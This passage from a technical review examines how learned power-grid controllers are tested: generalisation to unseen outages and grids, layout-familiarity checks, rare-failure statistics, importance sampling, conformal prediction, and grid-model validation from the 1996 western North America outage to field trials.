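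The way engineers draw the graph also matters. De Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2025), in *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control*, note that the usual graph links only equipment that is currently connected. A graph neural network that uses it can't distinguish two lines on different busbars of one substation from two lines at different substations, although a single action could connect the first pair. They added a separate type of link for equipment that switching could connect. Degenkolb and colleagues found no advantage for this richer graph. Their controller completed 93.3% of episodes with it and 96.2% with the usual one. De Jong and colleagues suspect that designs like Degenkolb's, which mix graph layers with ordinary ones, partly avoid the problem.

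### Outages held out of training

De Jong and colleagues also directly tested unseen outages on the 14-bus grid. They trained neural networks to imitate slower controllers that choose actions by simulation. The training data covered the full grid and the loss of any one of six lines, and they kept all cases with line 1 or line 3 out of service for testing. The neural networks then operated the grid in closed loop for simulated days, with two four-hour outages a day.

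| | Fixed-input network | Usual graph | Richer graph | Richer graph, trained on the held-out outages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same action as the imitated controller, familiar layouts | 76.6% | 73.0% | 78.5% | – |
| Same action, held-out outages | 34.7% | 61.1% | 65.1% | 80.7% |
| Days completed, familiar outages | 86.3% | 85.3% | 87.8% | – |
| Days completed, held-out outages | 83.7% | 86.1% | 88.0% | 92.7% |

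The fixed-input network's accuracy fell by more than half, yet it completed almost as many days as before, and the graph networks completed slightly more. This is partly because several actions often work equally well, and partly because the held-out outages were easier to survive. A policy that never acts completed 54.2% of days with the held-out outages and 46.6% with the outages used in training. A fairer comparison is between two networks of the same design. The one trained on the held-out outages failed on 7.3% of days, and the one without that training failed on 12.0%.

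Learned controllers can also perform poorly on familiar layouts. The richer graph network chose the same action as the controller it imitated in 95.3% of cases with no substation split, but in only 64.1% of cases with one. Nearly half the test cases had no split, which raised the overall average.

Two lines are a small sample. Engineers could hold out each of the 20 lines in turn, training a new policy each time, to measure how well the training method prepares a policy for outages it hasn't seen. This wouldn't directly test the deployed policy, which developers would normally train on every outage they can simulate.

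A single outage changes a large grid less than a small one. In *Transferable Graph Learning for Transmission Congestion Management via Busbar Splitting*, Rajaei, Palensky and Cremer (2025) trained graph networks to suggest which substations an optimiser should consider splitting. The networks make a one-shot prediction rather than controlling the grid in a closed loop. Their suggestions were measured by F1 score, which is 1 when a network finds every useful split and suggests no useless ones. On the 14-bus grid with a line out, a network trained without outages scored 0.81, while one trained on single outages scored 0.96. On the 118-bus grid, both kinds of network scored 0.88.

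Averages like these can again hide the few outages that matter most. In *Towards Generalization of Graph Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025), a neural network that imitates a power system calculation predicted accurately for a majority of the single outages it hadn't trained on, but the N-1 rule covers every single outage. The paper also reports that training on a few high-impact outages made predictions robust across single outages, so developers don't have to generate training data for all of them.

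### A different grid

Performance falls much further on a new grid. When Rajaei and colleagues applied their networks to a grid absent from training, the F1 scores were between 0.28 and 0.39. Retraining the input and output stages on 10% of the new grid's samples raised the scores to between 0.77 and 0.92.

In *Topology-Aware Graph Reinforcement Learning for Energy Storage Systems Optimal Dispatch*, Gao, Orfanoudakis and colleagues (2026) tested closed-loop policies that charge and discharge batteries on distribution grids with 34 and 69 buses. They scored each policy by the money it saved, as a share of what an optimiser with perfect foresight would save. On six rewired versions of each grid, most scores stayed near their original levels of about 75% on the smaller grid and 55% on the larger. But one graph design fell from 73% to about 55% on two versions of the smaller grid that each differed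 from the original by only two connections.

The researchers then tested the policies on the grid they had not been trained on. Policies trained on the 69-bus grid achieved about 50% on the 34-bus grid, and those trained on the 34-bus grid achieved about 30% on the 69-bus grid. Voltage violations increased in both cases. One design made electricity more expensive than it was with no battery control.

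In *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow*, Sanghi, Bhagavathula and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on several grids helps neural networks approximate power flow calculations on a new one. Neural networks trained on grids with 30, 57 and 118 buses did about as well on an unseen 500-bus grid as those trained on the 118-bus grid alone, and worse than those trained on the 500-bus grid itself. Randomly varying the lines' electrical properties during training helped more, reducing one design's error by up to 54.6%. Adding random outages helped one design but could make the others worse, perhaps because nobody had checked that the resulting grids could operate.

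### Recognising an unfamiliar layout

The simplest safeguard is a list of tested layouts. If the current switch positions aren't on it, the system under test blocks the policy and hands control to an operator or a fallback rule. If the switch data is correct, this check catches every untested layout, but it also blocks the policy on many harmless ones.

A similarity test is more permissive. Za'ter, Sajadi and Hodge (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Multi-Task Learning Based Framework for Power System Security Assessment*, built one for a network that classifies grid states as secure or insecure and doesn't control anything. They describe each layout by its singular values, a list of numbers that summarises a matrix. The difference between two layouts with singular values σᵢ and τᵢ is

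> d = √[(1/n) Σ(σᵢ − τᵢ)²].

They average d over all the training layouts. On a 68-bus grid, an average above 16 means that the network needs retraining.

The evidence for that threshold is thin. Only one of the 22 test layouts was absent from training, and the researchers had chosen it to differ greatly from the normal layout. Most of the methods they compared did far worse on it than on the others, but one extreme case can't show how much a layout can differ before performance becomes unreliable.

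Averaging also causes errors. If each layout had only one singular value, 10 for half the training layouts and 40 for the rest, a new layout with a value of 25 would be 15 away from every training layout. Its average distance would be 15, and it would pass. A layout with a value of 10 would have the same average distance, although it matches half the training data. Comparing each layout with its nearest training layout would separate the two, with distances of 15 and 0. Even with that change, if the matrix records only connections, renumbering the buses leaves its singular values unchanged, so the test can give the same result for two outages in different places.

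Za'ter and colleagues also measure the Mahalanobis distance from the current operating point to the 50 nearest ones in the training data. This distance accounts for measurements that usually rise and fall together. If two lines normally share power equally, loadings of 90% and 30% are unusual as a pair even if each is common separately. But when a line that carries almost no power trips, the measurements barely change, so the distance may not reveal the outage even if the policy's next action relies on that line.

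Even a fairly accurate check makes many errors over a day. Suppose 5% of a policy's 288 daily decisions fall on unfamiliar layouts, and a check catches 90% of those but flags 5% of the rest. It would correctly hand about 13 decisions to operators, hand over another 14 unnecessarily, and miss one or two. The necessary handovers would tend to come during storms and faults, when operators are busiest.

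Whoever takes over from the policy also inherits the layout it created. Marchesini and colleagues use a rule that restores the original layout one substation at a time whenever every line is below 95% of its rating. A fallback could do the same, as long as it simulates each step before taking it.

Simulation can also catch bad actions when the layout is unfamiliar. De Jong and colleagues blocked any action that would push line loadings past their limits in simulation. On the held-out outages, this cut the richer graph network's failed days from 12.0% to 8.5%. Handing control to the slower N-1 controller whenever a line exceeded its limit cut failed days to 4.6% for the graph network and 5.5% for the fixed-input network. The N-1 controller needs 4.7 seconds per decision, which is fast enough for five-minute steps but not for emergency load shedding.

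### When a grid change calls for new tests

Operators know the layout for planned maintenance in advance, so engineers can test the policy on it before work starts and, if the policy fails, switch it off until the work ends. Faults happen without warning, so engineers have to test the likely outages beforehand and rely on a layout check for the rest.

A new line or power station changes the flows in every layout, including layouts where the policy has already passed its tests, so the policy needs a full retest. It may also need a new list of actions. Dogoulis and Cordy note that a leading controller for the 118-bus grid can't run on other grids until developers regenerate its entire action set, which takes a huge amount of computation.

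For smaller changes, such as replacing a transformer, engineers can recalculate the line outage distribution factors, which Degenkolb and colleagues define as the fraction of a lost line's flow that moves to each remaining line. Suppose line A carries 80 MW, and line B carries 55 MW and has a rating of 100 MW. If 50% of A's flow moves to B when A trips, B carries 95 MW. If the change to the grid raises that fraction to 60%, B carries 103 MW and is overloaded. Engineers should rerun every test in which these factors or the remaining margins have changed noticeably. The policy should be acting during these tests, because engineers can't predict its response from the factors.

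Operators should also compare the grid with its state at the last full test, rather than just before the latest change. Four upgrades that each add 5 to a similarity score would not individually exceed a threshold of 16, but together they could reach 20. Rajaei and colleagues warn that operators find it hard to notice when a model has become outdated. A rising number of handovers is one sign they can track without running new simulations.

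## How many clean runs count as evidence?

When a policy passes every run of a retest, engineers can use the number of runs to calculate an upper limit on how often it fails. The retest doesn't show that the policy never fails, because its failures may be too rare to have appeared.

### The rule of three

Suppose a policy fails in a proportion p of runs, and the runs are independent. The chance of n clean runs in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers can rule out any p for which this chance is below 5%. The largest p that they can't rule out satisfies

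> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 in 3/n comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. After 300 clean runs, the failure probability is below about 1%, at 95% confidence. Drug regulators require the same rule for side effects that never appeared in trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The rule also gives an upper bound on the rate of missed alarms in a security classifier, but only insecure test states count towards n.

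Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. If one run fails, the upper limit on the failure rate becomes 4.7/n, where n is the number of runs, and the same claim takes about 47,000 runs.

Even one failure in 10,000 decisions can be a high rate in service. A policy that decides every five minutes makes 105,120 decisions a year, so at that rate it would fail about ten times a year. To show that it fails less than once in ten years, engineers would need about 3.2 million clean decisions, or 30 years of simulated operation.

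### Why the count can mislead

Time steps in one scenario are not independent. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (2023) tests topology policies on 200 scenarios of 8,064 steps each, about 1.6 million steps. Suppose a policy completed such a test without an overload. Dividing 3 by 1.6 million gives an upper limit of 1.9 overloaded steps per million, or about one every five years. But only the 200 scenarios are independent, and dividing 3 by 200 gives an upper limit of 1.5% of scenarios with an overload. If each overload lasts a single step, the two calculations agree. If the policy can't handle a certain line outage and the overload lasts four hours, a bad scenario contains 48 overloaded steps, and the limit rises to about nine overloaded steps a year.

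*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives several reasons why software failures cluster. Inputs can drift into a region where the software fails and stay there, or one failure can corrupt the software's internal state and cause others. The paper also shows that clean tests can eventually lower an assessor's confidence. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a policy's failures are independent and occur once in 100,000 runs on average. The alternative is that failures cluster so strongly that either every run in a test fails, with a probability of 10%, or none does. After 1,000 clean runs, the assessor is 91% sure that failures are independent. After 100,000 clean runs, the assessor is only 79% sure, because a policy with independent failures would probably have failed by then, while one with clustered failures would still have a 90% chance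 of a clean test.

The rule also assumes that engineers draw test scenarios at random from the conditions the policy will face. *Evaluation of Look-ahead Economic Dispatch Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tests a dispatch policy on 123 scenarios, which combine 41 demand patterns with three similar line outages, including the one the policy was designed for. Even if the policy passed all 123, engineers could not conclude that its failure rate in service is below 2.4%, because those outages are not a random sample. Testing on deliberately hard scenarios can instead exaggerate the failure rate.

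Excluding scenarios also narrows the claim. *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions* (2024) leaves out three of 1,000 scenarios because the simulator couldn't solve the power flow, so an upper limit on the failure rate based on the other 997 doesn't cover the excluded 0.3%.

Reusing the same tests during development also weakens the result. A policy that fails once in 10,000 runs has a 5% chance of completing 30,000 without a failure. If developers try 20 such versions, each with different weaknesses, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. They can restore 95% confidence by doubling the number of runs to 60,000 or, as with recorded storms, by keeping some scenarios for one final test.

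More test runs cannot show how a policy handles conditions that the tests leave out. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) reports that the first L2RPN competition used only conditions typical of winter months, when load peaks. Suppose a policy makes a decision every five minutes, 1% of its decisions fall during storms, and its tests include no storms. If it gets half of the storm decisions wrong, it will make more than 500 wrong decisions a year despite a perfect test result.

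### Importance sampling

To estimate a blackout probability of one in a million to within about 10%, engineers would need around 100 million ordinary runs. Importance sampling needs far fewer because it makes failures more common in the simulation and then corrects for this:

1. Raise the probabilities of disturbances that are likely to cause a failure.
2. Run the simulation and record which runs fail.
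3. Give each failed run a weight equal to its true probability divided by its probability in the simulation.
4. Add up the weights and divide by the total number of runs.

Suppose a blackout happens when lines A and B trip in the same hour, and each trips independently with a probability of 0.001. The true blackout probability is one in a million. If engineers raise each line's trip probability to 0.1 in simulation, about 100 of 10,000 runs end in a blackout. Each blackout run gets a weight of (0.001/0.1)², or 0.0001. The weights add up to about 0.01, and dividing by 10,000 gives an estimate of about one in a million.

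The method fails when engineers overlook a cause. Suppose a faulty measurement, with a probability of 1 in 100,000, makes the policy open the wrong line and causes a blackout by itself. The true probability of a blackout is then 11 in a million. Engineers who don't know about this fault leave its probability unchanged, and nine times out of ten it won't occur in their 10,000 runs. They then report one in a million, which is 11 times too low, and can't tell from the data that the estimate is wrong. If the fault does occur, that run has a weight of about 1.2, and the estimate is about 11 times too high.

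In *Towards High-Efficiency Cascading Outage Simulation and Analysis in Power Systems*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2016) applied importance sampling to cascades without a learned policy. At each stage of a cascade, they multiplied every component's calculated chance of failing by a factor such as 1.5 and updated the run's weight.

On a 300-bus grid, 2,000 weighted runs produced cascades that cut off up to 1,400 MW, with an estimated probability near 10⁻⁸. In 50,000 ordinary runs, no cascade cut off more than 1,000 MW. Below that size, both methods gave almost the same probabilities, which supports the weighted estimates for smaller cascades but doesn't check those for larger ones. On a model of a Chinese provincial grid with 1,122 buses, 2,000 ordinary runs produced no cascade of 4,000 MW or more, while 2,000 weighted runs produced some of at least 6,000 MW.

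Raising the factor to 2 on the 300-bus grid uncovered cascades of more than 2,000 MW, but made the estimates less precise for losses below 600 MW. The largest cascades had an estimated probability near 10⁻¹⁶. With one initial disturbance an hour, a cascade that unlikely would occur about once in a trillion years. No outage model is accurate enough to support such a figure.

Engineers can also let an algorithm choose the raised probabilities. *Real-Time Dynamic N-1 Screening* (2026) describes the cross-entropy method, which adjusts them after each batch of runs. The method can still miss a cause of failure that never appears in the early batches.

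### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting leaves the probabilities unchanged and divides the path to a blackout into stages:

1. Run 1,000 simulations and save the state whenever a line first passes 90% of its rating.
2. Start 1,000 new runs from the saved states, with fresh random disturbances, and save the states in which a line passes 100%.
3. Repeat the process for a line trip and then for a blackout.
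4. Multiply the fractions of runs that reached each level.

If 100, 50, 20 and 10 runs out of 1,000 reach the four levels in turn, the estimated blackout probability is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.01, or one in a million. This takes only 4,000 runs, although the estimate is rough because so few runs reach the last level. If the policy has a memory, each saved state must include it.

Splitting works poorly when the chosen levels don't lead towards the failure. If a policy can cause a blackout by opening the wrong line while every loading is below 60%, engineers discard the runs closest to that failure because they don't reach the first level. The new runs can also be too similar to each other. If most of them descend from two original runs, 1,000 of them contain much less information than 1,000 independent runs. Guo and colleagues cite earlier uses of splitting on cascading blackouts, but warn that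 each stage may still need a huge number of runs on a large grid.

Unlike adaptive stress testing, importance sampling and splitting estimate the total probability of all failures.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction gives a limit on how bad the next run is likely to be. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. Engineers run the closed loop K times and give each run a score, such as its highest line loading. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. The next run's score will be no higher than this with probability at least 1 − δ.

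With 99 runs and δ = 5%, the limit is the 95th lowest score. If that score is a loading of 97%, the next run has at least a 95% chance of staying at or below 97%. This holds for any policy and any grid, as long as the runs are exchangeable, meaning every order of the scores is equally likely. Independent runs under the same mix of conditions are exchangeable.

The guarantee is also an average over all the sets of runs that engineers might have drawn. With 9,999 runs, the highest score is a valid limit for δ = 1 in 10,000 in this average sense. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) gives the distribution for a single set, which implies that in 37% of such sets the true chance of exceeding the limit is above 1 in 10,000. To be 95% confident about the set they have, engineers need about 30,000 runs, as under the rule of three.

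The guarantee can fail badly when conditions change, as Manoharan (2026) shows in *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift*. After a controller picks an operating point, single-line outages that score low on a fast approximation skip the full AC power flow calculation. Manoharan used past data to set the cutoff so that at most 15% of the skipped outages would overload a line. When load drifted away from those data, the share rose to 50–86% on grids with 118 and 1,354 buses.

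The proposed remedy is to run the full calculation on a fresh random sample of outages at every decision. If none of 15 sampled outages causes an overload, there is 90% confidence that at most 15% of the outages they were drawn from would cause one. A sample of 45 with no overloads lowers that limit to 5%. On three grids, the method avoided 29% to 75% of the full calculations, and on average at most 1.2% of the skipped outages caused overloads. In a separate test on the 300-bus grid, a controller that minimised cost made overloads after an outage about twice as common, and the method avoided only 16% of the full calculations.

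Manoharan's tests did not include a learned policy. A limit of 15% is also far weaker than the N-1 rule. At a limit of 1%, the 118- and 300-bus grids had too few outages for sampling, so the method had to check every one.

### When "verification" means sampling

Some papers use "verification" to mean that no counterexample appeared among samples. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis*, from October 2025, trains neural networks to classify whether a microgrid is stable after a small disturbance, but not to control it. The verification step draws 20,000 equipment settings that the networks classified as stable and checks each with a conventional calculation. Any counterexamples are added to the training data for another round. If there are none, the networks are tested on 40,000 new settings.

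By the rule of three, 40,000 clean settings show with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1 in 13,000 of the settings classed as stable are unstable. But on a 123-bus microgrid, the networks passed only in the 412th round of training. Even if every round had included the final test, correcting for the repeated attempts would raise the limit only to about 1 in 4,400. This is useful evidence for settings drawn in the same way on the same layout, but not proof.

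The result does not hold for every layout. When the researchers removed one bus at a time from the 123-bus microgrid, they found counterexamples in 2 of the 42 cases.

The paper also describes networks trained to analyse the stability of transmission grids after large disturbances. For small grids, a solver checks the required conditions over the whole input range, which is verification in the strict sense. For 100 large layouts, the researchers instead tested 100 million samples per layout. Clean samples put a very low upper limit on the failure rate within each layout, but because only 100 layouts were tested, up to about 3% of similar layouts could still fail.

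A low failure rate also doesn't limit how severe the failures can be, as the worst cases of the optimal power flow networks showed.

### Weighting failures by consequence

A brief overload and a cascade both count as one failure under the rule of three. Guo and colleagues instead define blackout risk as the average load lost per run, counting only losses of at least Y₀:

> Risk(Y₀) = E[Y × 1(Y ≥ Y₀)]

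Here Y is the load lost, and the last factor is 1 if the loss reaches Y₀ and 0 otherwise.

Suppose policy A cuts off 10 MW in one run in 1,000, and policy B causes a 20,000 MW cascade in one run in 100,000. Policy B fails a hundredth as often, but it loses an average of 0.2 MW per run, 20 times policy A's 0.01 MW. In a test of 30,000 runs, policy A would fail about 30 times, while policy B would have a 74% chance of no failures. Choosing the policy with fewer failures would therefore usually favour the more dangerous one.

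An average over all runs can also hide a rare disaster, so *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) uses measures that focus on the worst runs. The paper tests neural controllers in closed loop on a small car and an underwater vehicle, but the same measures would work for a grid. Suppose 95 of 100 runs lose no load, four lose 10 MW and one loses 2,000 MW. The value-at-risk at 95% is the smallest loss that at least 95% of runs don't exceed, which is zero. The conditional value-at-risk is the average loss over the worst 5% of runs, which is 408 MW.

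After a clean test, engineers can put an upper bound on the average loss only if they also know the largest possible loss. The 300-bus grid can lose at most its total load of 24,000 MW, so 30,000 clean runs are consistent with an average loss of up to 2.4 MW per run, 12 times that of policy B. Engineers could therefore set separate limits, such as one brief overload in 1,000 runs and one cascade in 10 million. Testing the overload limit takes 3,000 clean runs. Testing the cascade limit takes 30 million, so they would probably have to use importance sampling or splitting to estimate the probability of a cascade.

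## What does a pass in simulation say about the real grid?

Thirty million simulated runs without a failure can't reveal an error in the simulator, because every run contains the same error. A proof has the same weakness, since it holds only for the grid model it assumes. AI is making it much easier to prove that software such as the policy's code is correct, so the grid model is becoming the more likely source of undetected errors.

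### The outage that the model missed

On 10 August 1996, the grid of western North America, which was run by conventional equipment and human operators, broke into four islands, and 7.49 million customers lost power. *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage* (Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt, 1999) reconstructs the sequence. At 15:42:37, a line carrying 1,300 MW sagged close to a tree and tripped, and voltages fell along the lower Columbia River. Five minutes later, faulty protection began to trip 13 generators at one hydropower plant. Power started to swing across the grid about once every four seconds, and the swings grew until the lines between Oregon and California disconnected at 15:48:52.

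When Kosterev and colleagues ran these events through the planners' standard model, the swings died away and the grid stayed stable. The simulated frequency fell only 60% as far as the real one. Even a controller that never acts could have passed a test based on this simulation.

The researchers had to make five changes before the model reproduced the outage:

- They added the detailed controls of a DC line to southern California. The old model held its power constant, but on the day its power also began to swing, and the swings across the grid grew.
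- They added the automatic control that replaced the lost generation from other plants, which put more stress on the lines.
- They stopped large steam plants from raising their output as soon as frequency fell.
- They added the voltage controls and limits of generators on the lower Columbia.
- They replaced part of the simple load model with motors, to represent air conditioners and irrigation pumps.

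The repaired model matched the recordings well. Just before the break-up, the recorded damping was −7.62% and the simulated damping was −6.35% (negative damping means that swings grow). But the researchers made the load changes last, because the simulated swings were still dying away too fast, so the match is partly a fit to this one event.

NERC's *Power System Model Validation* (2010) reports that this work took about a year and a half. Meanwhile, operators cut the limit on the lines between Oregon and California from 4,800 MW to 3,200 MW, and restoring it depended on successful validation.

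### Where grid models go wrong

Load is the hardest part to model, because nobody knows exactly which appliances are running. After 1996, western planners modeled the same share of load as motors everywhere, and adjusted that share until simulations matched the swings of 1996 and a later event in 2000. But NERC found that the resulting model showed voltage recovering instantly after a short circuit, even in events where stalled air conditioners had delayed the recovery. A load-shedding policy trained on this model could learn not to shed load in the emergencies it is meant for.

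Generators also behave differently from their models. In tests in May 2001, western operators switched off automatic generation control across the interconnection and dropped generation at the Grand Coulee and Hoover dams. Many thermal plants did not respond to the low frequency. For a 2004 disturbance, the model overstated a nuclear plant's reactive power output by nearly 50%. A voltage policy tested on such a model would rely on reactive power that the real plant doesn't supply.

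Wind and solar plants connect to the grid through inverters, whose control software determines how they respond to a change in voltage. A simulation that models these plants as following the rules can miss a cascade like the Iberian one. Wrong relay settings in the model cause similar errors. If a relay trips at 1.10 times normal voltage but the model has 1.15, the error shows only when voltage rises to a level between the two, because the simulated plant then stays connected after the real one has tripped.

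A policy in a control room usually gets its inputs from a state estimator, software that estimates the full state of the grid from incomplete measurements. Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues explain in *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (2021) that the estimator inserts small fictitious loads where its estimate doesn't match the measurements, and these can add up to a significant error.

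They also describe a mismatch between control room models, which include every breaker, and planning models, which usually leave breakers out. In one European incident, a breaker joining two busbars opened and split a substation. Lines overloaded, and the grid separated into two islands within 20 seconds. Planning studies had neglected this kind of event because their models had no breakers. A topology policy works by opening and closing breakers, so a test on a model without them would leave out the policy's own actions.

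Steady-state simulators such as Grid2Op can't show the 1996 swings, however accurate their data. The sequence from the first line trip to the separation took 6 minutes and 15 seconds. A policy that acts every five minutes would have acted once or twice in that time.

### Carrying model error into the evidence

Training a controller on a wrong grid model and testing it on the correct one can measure its sensitivity to model error. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this with the grid operator ISO New England in *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*. They trained voltage-control policies on models of 14- and 200-bus grids in which every line's impedance, its opposition to current, was wrong by up to 20%. On the correct models, the policies still brought voltages within limits, but the errors affected how well they reduced power losses.

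Shi and colleagues go too far in concluding that this result proves the policies suitable for real grids. Their "correct" grid was another steady-state model, and they varied only impedance. Impedance is one of the better-known quantities, because engineers can check it by measuring voltage and power at both ends of a line. A more demanding test would vary the load model, plant responses and delays.

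Conformance testing carries recorded errors into a proof. Zhou and Zhang did this for the microgrids described earlier, in which the neural network modelled part of the grid and did not control it. Engineers can apply the same procedure to a controller:

1. Replay a recorded disturbance through the model, starting from the recorded state.
2. Find the smallest error range that, added to the model's equations, makes the computed sets contain the recording.
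3. Repeat this for every recording and take a range that covers all the results.
4. Run the safety proof again with that range added to the disturbances, and note how much margin remains.

The earlier frequency example shows how quickly the margin can shrink. At each step, the policy halves the deviation and load changes shift it by up to 0.2 Hz. The largest possible deviation is therefore 0.2/(1 − 0.5), or 0.4 Hz, and the limit is 0.5 Hz. The table shows what happens when the model is wrong in three ways.

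| Grid behaviour | Largest deviation | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| As modelled | 0.40 Hz | 0.10 Hz |
| Unexplained errors of up to 0.03 Hz per step | 0.46 Hz | 0.04 Hz |
| Corrections 20% weaker than modelled | 0.50 Hz | 0 |
| Measurements one step late | 0.67 Hz | −0.17 Hz |

In the second row, the errors raise the largest push to 0.23 Hz, so the deviation can reach twice that, 0.46 Hz. The proof would fail if the errors exceeded 0.05 Hz. In the third row, each step leaves 60% of the deviation instead of half. The delay has the worst effect because the policy keeps correcting a deviation that has already shrunk. This makes the frequency overshoot, and load changes that reverse in time with the overshoot make it larger.

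The error range is only as reliable as the recordings used to set it. If engineers set it to the largest error in 20 independent disturbances, they can be 95% confident only that at most 14% of similar disturbances would exceed it. They should also leave some recordings out of the fit, as with storms, to check whether the range covers them. A worse problem is that the recordings come from a grid run by the old controllers, and a learned policy may take the grid into states nobody has recorded.

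Rules on model validation grew out of the 1996 outage. *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015) reports that the western reliability council began requiring performance tests of power plants, with updates every five years. In 2010, NERC found that engineers regularly checked models of individual plants but not models of the whole grid. Its standard MOD-033 now requires planners to compare their system models with the grid's actual behaviour, in steady state and during a disturbance, generally at least once every two years. This comparison would include a learned policy's effects only once the policy was operating.

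### From the simulator to the live grid

Each stage between simulation and automatic control replaces part of the model with something real.

| Stage | Errors it can reveal | Errors it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| High-fidelity simulation, with dynamics and protection | Instability that a steady-state simulator leaves out | Wrong data in the detailed model |
| Hardware in the loop, with real controllers and relays wired to a real-time simulator | Late or lost messages, slow computation, faulty relay logic | Wrong models of loads and power plants |
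| Shadow mode, with live data but no action | Missing or mislabelled data, unfamiliar layouts, frequent false alarms | The grid's response to the policy's actions |
| Operator-approved actions | Differences between the predicted and measured effect of an action | The effects of actions that operators refuse |
| Limited automatic action | Conflicts with other controllers, problems that build up over many actions | The response to rare faults and to actions outside the limits |

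In shadow mode, a policy proposes actions from live measurements but doesn't carry them out, so engineers can't observe how the grid would respond. Suppose the policy proposes to split a substation, but operators redispatch a generator instead. Five minutes later, the policy receives measurements from the redispatched grid, not from the one it would have created. A month of shadow mode at this interval produces 8,640 proposals but never tests two of the policy's actions in sequence. Engineers can simulate what each proposal would have done, but the result again depends on the model. They may also wait years for a fault that requires emergency load shedding.

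Shadow mode is still worth doing because it tests the inputs. It can show that a policy misreads a failed meter, or that state estimation errors make it propose a different action every five minutes. Cassiadoro and colleagues warn that operators may switch off a tool that produces false alarms, and that a tool can do more harm once operators trust it, because a wrong result may then lead to a costly and unnecessary action. They say that testing a new tool before operators use it typically takes many years.

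The first evidence of how the real grid responds comes from actions that operators approve. Engineers should write down the expected change in flows and voltages before each action and compare it with the measurements afterwards. If a split is predicted to lower a line's loading by 16 percentage points but lowers it by only 10, the engineers have found a model error while the stakes are low. However, operators approve the actions that look safe to them, so success with those actions is weak evidence about the rest.

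Disturbances caused by existing automatic schemes can provide the same kind of check. In May 2014, a remedial action scheme in the Pacific Northwest disconnected 2,563 MW of generation after a line tripped while a parallel line was out for construction. WECC's *Model Validation Studies for Pacific Northwest RAS Event* (2014) used the event to test the accuracy of the western grid's models. A learned policy that can trip generators would cause similar disturbances, so engineers could replay such events in simulation before giving it control.

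Operators could let the controller automatically take only a few reversible switching actions, in one area and at times when the grid would survive the worst of them. They would widen these limits only as the grid's measured responses kept matching predictions.

### How far learned controllers have come

*On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes a prototype of Grid Mind, a learned voltage controller, in the control centre of Jiangsu Electric Power Company in China. The prototype exchanged data every five minutes with the energy management system, the software that operators use to monitor and control the grid. The reported results come from numerical studies on snapshots of the real grid, which calculate the effect of each action rather than measure it. The results are therefore closer to those of shadow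 mode than to those of a trial of automatic control.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control* (2020) repeated an earlier Grid Mind experiment in simulation and found that two fixed sets of voltage settings were enough to solve every case without outages. A perfect score on such a test doesn't show that a policy has learned to respond to the state of the grid. Trials should therefore include a fixed-setting controller for comparison.

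HADREC, a US project on emergency control, ran from August 2019 to November 2022 with partners including Google and PacifiCorp, a western utility. The final report, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *High Performance Adaptive Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-based Real-time Emergency Control (HADREC)* (2023), describes tests on models with up to 20,000 buses. On PacifiCorp's models and data, the learned policy cut response time by about 20% and the amount of generation tripped by 70%, compared with current industrial practice. The team also connected the policy to commercial grid software and ran it on control-room data and the output of a state estimator.

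The report calls this a demonstration on a real-world system "with actual model and data", but it records no action on the live grid. The tests can reveal problems with real data formats and estimator errors, though they can't show whether PacifiCorp's loads and generators would respond as the model predicts.

Shi and colleagues also used a model of a real grid, ISO New England's. They trained a voltage policy on 20 selected outages and tested it on 10 new ones, in 5,000 scenarios. The policy corrected every voltage violation in a single step. To make the calculation manageable, they merged buses joined only by breakers, which reduced about 21,000 buses to 1,200. The result is therefore good evidence about how the policy handles unfamiliar line outages in steady state, but not about how it handles faults inside substations or the seconds after an outage.

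The laboratory's later work, *Towards Intelligent Emergency Control for Large-scale Power Systems* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2024), has the largest number of tests, with 56,000 scenarios run on a synthetic Texas grid of more than 3,000 buses. The learned controller cut off 26% less load on average than existing rule-based control and did better in 99.7% of scenarios, all but about 170. Every scenario used the same synthetic grid, so an error in how it represents stalled air conditioners could affect thousands of them.

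## How have learned security models fared in control rooms?

Learned controllers have barely acted on live grids, but engineers have tried for decades to bring a related kind of model into control rooms. These models are meant for dynamic security assessment (DSA), the task of judging whether the grid would remain stable in the seconds after a contingency, such as a fault. The standard method simulates each fault in small time steps, which was long too slow for real-time use. Since the 1980s, researchers have therefore trained models on simulated faults to predict the outcome almost instantly.

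Most of these models are classifiers that label the grid's state secure or insecure but leave any action to the operators. They are still the closest precedent for learned controllers, because they are also trained on simulations, must keep working as the grid changes and need the trust of the same engineers.

*Machine-Learning Approaches to Power-System Security Assessment* (Wehenkel, 1997) traces learned security models to Tom Dy Liacco, who proposed in the late 1960s using statistical pattern recognition to assess security in real time. Much of the later work has used decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a line carries more than 500 MW, and the answers lead to a label. Engineers can read the questions and compare them with what they already know about the grid.

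### From simulated faults to a decision tree

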